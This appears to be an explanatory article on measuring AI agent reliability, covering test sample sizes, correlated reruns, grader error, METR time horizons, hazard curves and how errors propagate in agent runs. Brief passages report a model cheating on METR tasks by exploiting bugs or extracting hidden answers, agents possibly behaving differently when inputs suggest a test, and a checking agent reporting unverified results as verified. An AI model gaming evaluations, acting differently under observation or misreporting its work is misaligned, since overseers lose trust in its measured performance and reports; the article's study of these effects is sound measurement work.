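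Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing could never establish the reliability required of life-critical software, such as an aircraft's flight controls. The usual target was around one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand.

They also rejected two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they showed that this would still require far too much testing. The other was to run several separately written versions of a program and multiply their failure probabilities. That calculation requires the versions to fail independently, and no feasible amount of testing could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

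Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year. They showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Few critics dispute the arithmetic, but one reply is that many systems can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion hours. Showing that an agent meets a target of one error in 10,000 actions takes about 30,000 trials without an error, which is feasible for many agents.

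Evidence other than tests can also support a claim that errors are very rare. Littlewood and John Rushby later developed an argument for software simple enough that it might contain no faults. Someone who is 90% sure that a program is free of faults can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail because of one, however long it runs. Nobody could reasonably be that confident about a language model, but the argument can apply to the ordinary code around an agent, such as a rule in the payment tool that blocks refunds above $200. A deployer that needs an extremely low rate of large wrong payments should therefore rely on the rule rather than on a test of the agent.

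### Why reruns are not independent evidence

The 3/n formula assumes independent trials, but runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. With m runs of each task and n runs in total, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is

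effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of runs on the same task, is 0.5. If an agent attempts 30 tasks 100 times each, its 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 59, independent runs.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 |
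| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 545 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

With 30 tasks, the effective sample size cannot exceed 60, no matter how many times the agent repeats them. If all 3,000 runs succeed, 3/n gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but with an effective sample size of 59 the bound is about 5%. The 5% figure is only a rough guide, because the formula for effective sample size describes the precision of an average, and because ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task, can't be estimated when every run succeeds. The deployer has to take ρ from other tests or assume a value.

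In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a real system. Three language models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard codes for nine substances. Each model tried each substance ten times, and three server errors left 267 valid runs. The effective sample size is therefore between 9 and 267. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of its 69 runs on substances with more than one code, but all seven involved the same substance. When the team counted substances instead of runs, its estimated range for the model's overall failure probability widened from 8–13% to 12–42%.

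The simulator databases have the same weakness. HuREX's 44,585 data points come from only 168 simulations, an average of about 265 each. If tasks within a simulation had a correlation of just 0.01, the effective sample size would be about 12,000.

Reruns are still useful for comparing two conditions on the same tasks, or for measuring the error rate in one dangerous situation. To estimate the average error rate across all refunds, the deployer should use its budget to test more refunds before running any of them many times.

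### Mistakes by the grader

An imperfect grader limits how low a measured error rate can go. Let f be the share of correct steps that the grader wrongly fails, and m the share of real errors that it misses. Then

measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the agent's true error rate is 0.001, and the grader catches every error but wrongly fails 0.5% of correct steps. The measured rate is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.005, or about 0.006, which is about six times the true rate. If a better model cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.0001, the measured rate falls by only 15%, to 0.0051.

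Subtracting the false alarms works only if the deployer knows their rate precisely. If reviewers recheck 2,000 correct steps and find that the grader wrongly failed 10, the false-alarm rate could be from 0.24% to 0.92%. The measured error rate of 0.6% would then be consistent with no real errors.

It is better to have people recheck the steps the grader marks as failed. In 100,000 steps, the grader marks about 600 as failed, of which about 100 are real errors. Reviewing those 600 removes the false alarms, so no one has to estimate their rate.

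Missed errors are harder to find because they are among more than 99,000 steps that passed. The deployer can plant known errors in correct records and count how many the grader catches, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the grader misses 20% of errors, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 375,000 trials with no detected errors instead of 300,000.

### What is easier with agents, and what is harder

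AI agents can be rerun cheaply under controlled conditions and logged completely, which removes several of the obstacles that slowed HRA. The NRC has released part of SACADA in a format that would suit such logs. Each row gives the number of trials and the number of unsatisfactory results for one set of conditions.

The logs should include the conditions for successes as well as failures. The HuREX team originally recorded detailed conditions only when an operator made an error. Kim explains that this exaggerates the conditions' effect on errors, because the same conditions are often present when operators succeed. The team later had to add the missing details.

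The main new difficulty is that the data go out of date. Human operators change slowly, but a provider can replace a model at any time. If the refund agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, collecting 300,000 calculated amounts takes 30 months, and the model will probably have changed by then. A provider may also update a model without changing its name. Tunctürk and colleagues disclose that they requested two of their models by general names rather than dated versions, so someone repeating the test later might get different models.

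Results from an old model can still contribute if the deployer gives them less weight. One of the SACADA analyses combined earlier beliefs with new counts in this way:

estimate = (prior rate × prior weight + new errors) / (prior weight + new trials)

Suppose the old model made 20 errors in 20,000 trials, a rate of 0.001, and the new one makes 6 in 2,000. If the deployer counts the old trials at a tenth of their number, they contribute 2 errors and a prior weight of 2,000 trials, and the estimate is (2 + 6)/(2,000 + 2,000) = 0.002. The new data alone would give 0.003. The deployer must judge how much weight to give the old trials, and a major change to the model could justify ignoring them.

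The test cases stay useful longer than the results, but they too can become less useful if they are made public and end up in a model's training data. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have memorized some of the hazard codes instead of reading them from the page.

Test conditions can also differ from real use. Test customers may write more clearly than real ones, and test databases may contain fewer contradictory records. An agent may behave differently if a detail in its input, such as a customer named "Test User", suggests a test. Kim's negligent operators are a human example of the same problem.

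A deployer can check whether error rates differ between testing and real work by grading a random sample of real decisions. Suppose the agent makes 10 errors in 5,000 eligibility decisions under test and 30 in 5,000 real ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so the test rate is too low to predict real errors. The gap could come from harder cases or from a change in the agent's behavior. To tell which, the deployer can replay the real cases in the test environment.

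### Pooling data across kinds of task

A deployer will have plenty of data on some actions and very little on others. Estimating each action's error rate separately gives unstable estimates for the rare ones, while using one average for all of them hides real differences. A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise that gives each kind of action its own error rate but assumes that the rates come from a shared distribution, which it estimates from all the data. This pulls each estimate toward the average, more strongly when there is less data.

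Each action's estimate can use the same formula as for old models, but the prior rate and its weight now come from the other actions. Suppose the refund agent's actions have an average error rate of 1%, and this average is given the weight of 200 trials. A new action, canceling an order, has no errors in 50 trials, so its estimate is (2 + 0)/(200 + 50) = 0.8%. Eligibility decisions have 60 errors in 2,000 trials, so their estimate falls only from 3% to 2.8%.

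*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, applies this idea in a framework called HIP-LLM. The framework groups tasks into domains and subdomains, pools data between related ones, and weights the results by the operational profile. The starting assumptions are hard to choose and matter a great deal when there is little data, so HIP-LLM repeats the calculation with many plausible sets of assumptions and reports the range of answers.

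In the hazard-code test, Tunctürk and colleagues used HIP-LLM to estimate failure rates separately for substances with one hazard code and with several. No model failed on the substances with one code, but the upper ends of their estimated ranges were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%. Because of pooling, the models that failed more often on the other substances got the higher values. That is reasonable if both kinds of page test the same skill. But pooling could also make a rare, dangerous action look safe because the agent is good at routine lookups, so a deployer should pool only actions that are likely to fail for similar reasons.

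The ranges reflect only the choice of assumptions, not sampling error. GPT-5-mini had no failures in 70 runs on substances with several codes, and the top of its range was 2.6%. The usual 95% upper bound for 70 independent runs without a failure is 4.2%, and these runs were not independent.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues caution against extending HIP-LLM to agents and long contexts, where it would have to represent how errors depend on one another. Pooling can improve the estimated error rate for each kind of action, but it doesn't show whether that rate changes as a run gets longer.

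## Whether agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer

An error rate is easiest to use if it stays constant throughout a task, as the (1 − p)^N model assumes. The best-known data for testing this assumption come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford first took METR's results as a sign that agents fail at a constant rate, and later as a sign that the rate falls as a task goes on. METR's curves are compatible with a constant, falling or rising rate.

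### METR's time horizon

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the "human time". It then runs an agent about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

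Here t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the human time at which it succeeds on half of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

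The horizons depend on uncertain measurements of how long tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a suite of 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the task times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

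Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or extracted hidden answers. By May 2026, METR also considered measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) has since updated the measurements, adding much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

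### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far, the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h:

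success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, METR's 50% horizon is its half-life. This is the (1 − p)^N model with minutes of human work in place of actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies a 1.2% chance of failing per minute of human work. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so it would have a 25% chance of completing a 118-minute task.

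To find the horizon for another success rate q, set (1/2)^(t/h) equal to q and take logarithms:

t/h = ln q / ln 0.5

For q = 0.8, this ratio is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For q = 0.99, it is 0.0145, or about 1/69. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a human 51 seconds or less. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

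Ord judged that this curve fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but did not run a formal comparison. The 80% horizons fit less well. A constant failure rate predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.32 of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, or 0.25 of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. These ratios are weaker evidence than direct measurements would be, because METR's curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit the 80% horizon separately, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

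People departed further from a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 1.5 hours, they would succeed on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives, but 12 hours is eight.) Perhaps people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but Ord also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability, which by itself would make success fall more slowly.

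### The case for a falling hazard

The Weibull curve, a standard extension of the constant-hazard model, lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

success rate = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. With κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% whenever the elapsed time doubles.

Ord abandoned the constant-hazard model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing Weibull curves fitted to METR's data. Every agent had a shape parameter κ below 1, which means its hazard fell as the task went on. Most agents had a κ around 0.6, while humans had about 0.37. Newer agents had lower hazards throughout, but their κ had hardly changed. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have a more human-like κ, which he had expected because its 80% horizon was unremarkable for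 such a long 50% horizon.

The choice of curve matters most for work that requires very high reliability. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |

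The last two curves agree at two hours and at eight, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. In the fits that Ord discussed, the factor was 20, and METR's curve fit the data slightly better overall. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

This uncertainty also affects forecasts. If horizons double every seven months, as in METR's original study, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 3.6 years after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, and 5.9 years after it under this Weibull curve.

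### A mix of easy and hard tasks

A curve can fall in this way even if the agent doesn't become safer as it works through a task. For example, half the tasks of every length might be easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure per hour of human work, and half might be hard, with a constant 50% chance.

| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
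|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The apparent hazard falls by almost half, although the hazard within each task stays the same or rises as the agent proceeds. The agent fails most of the long hard tasks, so 91% of its successes on 4-hour tasks are on easy ones. A Weibull curve through the 1-hour and 4-hour results has a κ of 0.76, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that the hazard falls within each task.

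Statisticians call this unobserved difference between tasks frailty. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) defines it as an unobserved number, fixed over time, that multiplies an individual's hazard. Here the individual is a task, and all runs of the task share its frailty.

With a continuous range of difficulty, the mixture can reproduce METR's curve exactly. *Normalised Local Hazard Plots* (2026) gives the formula for constant hazards that follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like or skewed shape for positive numbers. If the distribution has mean m and variance mv, the hazard of the whole group at time t is

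m / (1 + vt)

When v equals m, the success rate is 1/(1 + mt), which is METR's curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 1/m. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, almost exactly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that any METR curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazards rise. β is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was across the whole range in METR's original study. A κ of 0.6 shows only that the hazard within a task doesn't fall more steeply than a κ of 0.6 would imply. Ord had warned of this in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and the warning also applies to the later Weibull fits.

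Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If every such task had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% would have the same result in all six attempts. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, although a constant hazard per minute would make the longer tasks much harder.

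The two explanations suggest different places for a deployer to put checks. If the hazard really falls during a task, reviewers should concentrate on the start of each task. If each task has its own constant hazard, errors are just as likely late in a hard task as early in it, so it is better to identify the hard tasks.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of each task provide information that single runs don't. In the two-group example, an agent succeeds in both of two separate runs of the same 1-hour task with probability 81% if the task is easy and 25% if it is hard. The average, 53%, equals the single-run success rate on 2-hour tasks because, with a constant hazard, two 1-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as one 2-hour run.

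Zhao extends this to hazards that change. Let k be the Weibull shape within a single task, to distinguish it from the κ of the curve for all tasks. Then

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = single-run success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t

The multiplier is 2 for a constant hazard (k = 1) but only 1.41 for a rising hazard with k = 2. With k = 2, the two-run success rate on the 1-hour tasks would match the single-run rate on 1.41-hour tasks, which is 62%. If all the 1-hour tasks were equally hard, the two-run rate would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, its lowest possible value. In this example, a two-run rate between 49% and 53% therefore suggests a falling hazard, and a higher rate suggests a rising one.

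Zhao applied the method to METR's public records of individual runs. No interval in the main analyses included only falling hazards. In the newer release, the 95% intervals for nine of the ten leading agents included only rising hazards. GPT-5's k, for example, was about 2.2, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.8. But this result depends heavily on the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks with times from actual human attempts, all ten intervals included a constant hazard.

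The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent given the task's difficulty. Runs that METR launches together might share a server fault, which would make their results more alike and create a false appearance of rising hazards. Zhao's test found no clear sign of such a link between runs, but it would often miss a modest one. Frailty only scales a task's hazard up or down, so the model doesn't account for differences in where the difficult parts of tasks come.

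### The prefix assumption

METR's 4-hour tasks are also different tasks from its 2-hour ones and may be harder from the first minute, a problem that repeated runs don't solve. Reading the curve as a record of progress through a task assumes that the early steps of a task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 60% of 48-step tasks. Two different hazard patterns could produce these rates. If the prefix assumption holds, the agent gets through the first 24 steps of a long task 90% of the time, then fails in a third of the second halves it reaches, so its hazard rises during the task. Alternatively, it might fail in 22.5% of the halves it reaches, whether first or second, so its hazard is constant within a long task but higher than in a short one.

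Zhao proves that this problem is general. If each task's chance of success falls as the task gets longer, some set of hazards that satisfies the prefix assumption will match the final results exactly, even if the assumption is false, so more runs and better statistics can't show whether it is true. Final results can contradict the assumption only in special cases, such as when a longer version of a task has a higher success rate. A proper test requires recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point, such as step 24, in tasks of both lengths.

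### The same 24 steps in short and long tasks

Zhao built a task for this purpose. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next coefficient from one list and adds the next coefficient from the other. For example, starting from 2 with coefficients 3 and 1, the first answer is 7. The correct answer at every step is a single digit, and a program checks each answer. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task are identical to the 24-step task.

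Each of the four experiments used 100 new sets of numbers, with eight runs of each set at each length. Zhao decided on the main analyses before seeing the results and kept dated records of them, but did not register them with an outside body. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right in the 24-step task, compared with 573 of 800 in the 48-step task. The longer task lowered the score for 65 of the 100 sets, raised it for 17 and made no difference for 18. The other experiments gave the same direction:

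| Experiment | Steps compared | Task lengths | Fall in share of runs correct, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Repeat, same settings | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Repeat, developer's recommended settings | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Test of causes, Qwen3-8B | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
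| gpt-oss-20b | first 48 | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The second and third rows come from one experiment. Zhao doubled the lengths for gpt-oss-20b after it made almost no errors in the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so the larger effect on that model can't be compared directly with the effect on the other. At the longer length, 69 of its runs gave no readable answer and counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been correct, the fall would still be at least 22.8 points.

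With Qwen3-8B's recommended settings, the first 18 steps were almost as reliable in the 48-step task as in the 24-step task. On steps 19 to 24, however, the failure rate among runs still correct was 1.8% in the shorter task and 13.4% in the longer one. With gpt-oss-20b, the failure rate increased when even the shorter task had many steps left. On steps 25 to 30, it was 1.6% in the shorter task and 7.2% in the longer one.

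The hazard also rose within the long runs, and Zhao could test this without the prefix assumption. If no set of numbers had a higher hazard in the second half of a 48-step task, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would be at least the chance that two runs both got the first 24 right. In the pilot, the share was 49.5 percentage points lower than that chance, so at least some sets of numbers had a higher hazard in the second half.

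Using only final results would have exaggerated that rise. With the recommended settings, the same method gave a k of 7.45 from final results on tasks of both lengths, but 4.20 from progress within the 48-step runs. A similar effect in METR's tasks would make the hazards in Zhao's reanalysis appear to rise more steeply than they do, or to rise when they don't.

### Why the longer task was harder

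In a longer version of this task, the model has to produce more answers and its prompt contains longer lists. To separate the two effects, Zhao added versions that asked for only the first half of the answers. These needed an extra sentence telling the model where to stop, so that sentence is a third part of the total effect.

| Change | Qwen3-8B, points lost | gpt-oss-20b, points lost |
|---|---|---|
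| Add the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Double the length of the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Ask for all the answers and remove the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

A negative loss is a gain, and the parts in the second column don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding. The longer lists accounted for the largest part of the loss in both models. For Qwen3-8B, they accounted for essentially all of it, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half, and asking for more answers clearly mattered too.

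The experiment doesn't establish how longer lists cause errors. The model might pick the wrong entry more often, or it might lose track during its reasoning, which was 1.42 times as long with the longer lists. Zhao checked whether wrong answers matched the result of using a coefficient one or two places away from the correct one, and 727 of 1,066 did. But 402 of the same 1,066 also matched the result of using one five or six places away, so many of the matches are probably coincidences between single digits.

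The effect can occur even when steps don't depend on each other. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B sums that didn't use earlier answers, the model got the first 24 right in 99.9% of runs with 24 sums. In runs with 48 sums, that rate was 3.6 percentage points lower. This drop is smaller than the one in the chain, but the odds of an error rose by a larger factor. Zhao therefore draws no conclusion about whether dependence makes the effect worse.

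### Using an error rate from a short task

For HRA, this means that an error probability measured for an action in a short task may not hold for the same action in a long one. In the pilot, the average error rate over the first 24 steps was about 0.6% per step in the short task and 1.4% in the long one. Only 72% of long-task runs were still correct after 24 steps, which is already below the 76% that would be predicted for all 48 steps by squaring the short-task result of 87%.

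Length would then be one of an agent's performance shaping factors, and a deployer would need to measure its multiplier like any other. A deployer who reruns a decision from a saved context should keep everything the agent would have in real use, including material the decision doesn't need. Testing the refund agent with one order in the prompt could underestimate its error rate for a customer with forty orders.

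Zhao's paired design suits this kind of test. The deployer could run each of 100 refunds eight times alone and eight times as the first item in a longer job, with the same wording, and then subtract one success rate from the other for each refund. If length makes no difference, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the deployer can flip the signs at random thousands of times and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

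We don't know how large the effect would be for a working agent. Zhao tested two small open models on one synthetic task, with no tools, no feedback from an environment and no chance to look something up again. The size of the effect also varied for the same model and settings. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 of the short task was 1.8% with one group of 100 number sets and 5.4% with another. Nobody has yet shown that METR's longer tasks start with longer or more demanding inputs than its shorter ones.

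The experiments suggest that splitting a long job into shorter tasks can lower the error rate. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the failure rate in each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task. The new task had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning, so either change could have helped. A deployer who splits a job needs to verify the intermediate value, because the second half will start from it even if it is wrong.

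## What happens after an agent's first error

In the (1 − p)^N model, one error makes the whole task fail. A real agent may notice the error and fix it, carry on from a wrong belief, or make further errors because of the first. What happens after the first error affects how often long tasks fail and could help explain why the hazard sometimes rises during a run.

### Planting mistakes in the context

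A language model processes its earlier actions and their results again before each new step, so a mistake can influence later steps even if it did no immediate damage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a running sum in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common words. Each turn names a word, and the model adds its number to the total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

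The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the fall. They then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every past answer is correct, any fall since turn 1 must come from the longer context. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers grows, the errors are causing that further fall.

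Both effects appeared, and the researchers named the second one self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to the history. This is possibly because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a history full of mistakes probably continues with more of them.

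*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on an agent, using the small model Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. To isolate the effect of the text, the team paused runs partway through and added either failed turns or neutral turns of the same length to the history. All continuations of a run started from the same situation, with the same number of actions left.

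| Turns inserted | Points lost, failed turns | Points lost, neutral turns | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3–4.7 | 0.9–2.3 | 2.0–3.8 |
| 2 | 5.7–6.0 | 3.0–3.8 | 1.9–3.0 |
| 3 | 8.2–8.8 | 5.6–5.9 | 2.6–2.9 |

The ranges cover insertions a quarter of the way and halfway through a run. When three turns were inserted, about two-thirds of the loss came from the added text alone. Failures did cause extra loss, but far less than the 33-point gap in ordinary runs. Those runs often contained more failures, which had also used up actions, and their tasks were probably harder. The inserted actions changed nothing in the simulated house, so the test doesn't measure the damage a real error can do.

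### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the running sum. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their past answers were right or wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns also helped, because the latest total is the only earlier result needed for the next sum. Telling models to recheck their work was less useful. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

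This protection does not extend to every kind of task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two incorrect solutions, and told the models to verify each solution before writing a new one. On competition mathematics, most of the open models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. On one problem set, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% and GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88%. On another, GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82%. Each set had just 10 to 21 problems, chosen because strong open models solved them only some of the time, so the losses on ordinary problems may be smaller.

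Labeling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, new attempts were structurally closer to the wrong solution than attempts made without it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) adds that models become more confident after seeing earlier answers, even incorrect ones, so a deployer can't rely on low confidence to reveal a repeated mistake.

The two results are compatible. To compute a new sum, a model needs only the last total and one number, so it can ignore the rest of its record. When it sees a wrong solution to the same problem, it can follow that solution's reasoning. An agent retrying a failed task is closer to this second situation, and it may do better starting fresh than seeing its failed attempt. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, while taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved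 accuracy.

### Errors in recorded runs

Experiments with planted errors don't show how often agents recover in practice. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A language model drafted the labels, and human annotators made the final decisions. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when another command reported that the folder was not a repository.

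Among the 1,184 failed runs, the median length was 27 steps and the median decisive error came at step 7. For at least half of these errors, the point after which the agent never got back on track came no more than one step later. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and similarly found that the error originated a median of 18% of the way through the run.

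These positions don't show that agents are more error-prone at the start. In the coding study, 82% of failed runs continued without real progress after they could no longer recover. Those extra steps lengthen the run after the error, so the error looks earlier as a share of the run.

Agents often had the information they needed to correct themselves. In 72% of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

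That last result is weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which the agent fully corrected its error would probably have succeeded and been excluded. The annotator was a language model, and the team reports no human check of its judgments about evidence and responses.

Zhao, Li and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs included at least one error that the agent corrected. Error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Part of this difference may arise because, in failed runs, the team counted only responses made while recovery was still possible, which was often a very short time.

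*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 2,518 labeled agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, they never noticed the mistake, according to language-model judges. When they did notice, an error message had usually prompted them.

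After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for computer-use agents, even though the software agents' reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases. The team attributes this to tests, which reveal mistakes the agent overlooks when they fail and confirm the repair when they pass. The two sets of runs also differ in tasks and models, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. These figures describe whole runs, so they are not comparable with the 54.8% recovery rate on OSWorld, which counted individual errors.

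### Three reasons why errors cluster

Errors in the TRAVERSE data came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%.

An error can be more than ten times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one even when errors have no influence on each other, so this pattern alone doesn't show that one error causes the next. Suppose an agent gets 57% of steps wrong on 6% of tasks and 1.5% wrong on all the others, with independent errors within each task. Overall, the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 41% after a wrong one, because a wrong step is more likely to come from a hard task. A growing context could also cause clustering by making errors more common toward the end of every run.

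Repeated attempts at the same task by the same model separate the effect of task difficulty from other effects. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used such data to examine programs that predict whether a run will fail. They measured the chance that a program gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A program given only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 across all runs, but exactly 0.5 when the runs compared were of the same task by the same model.

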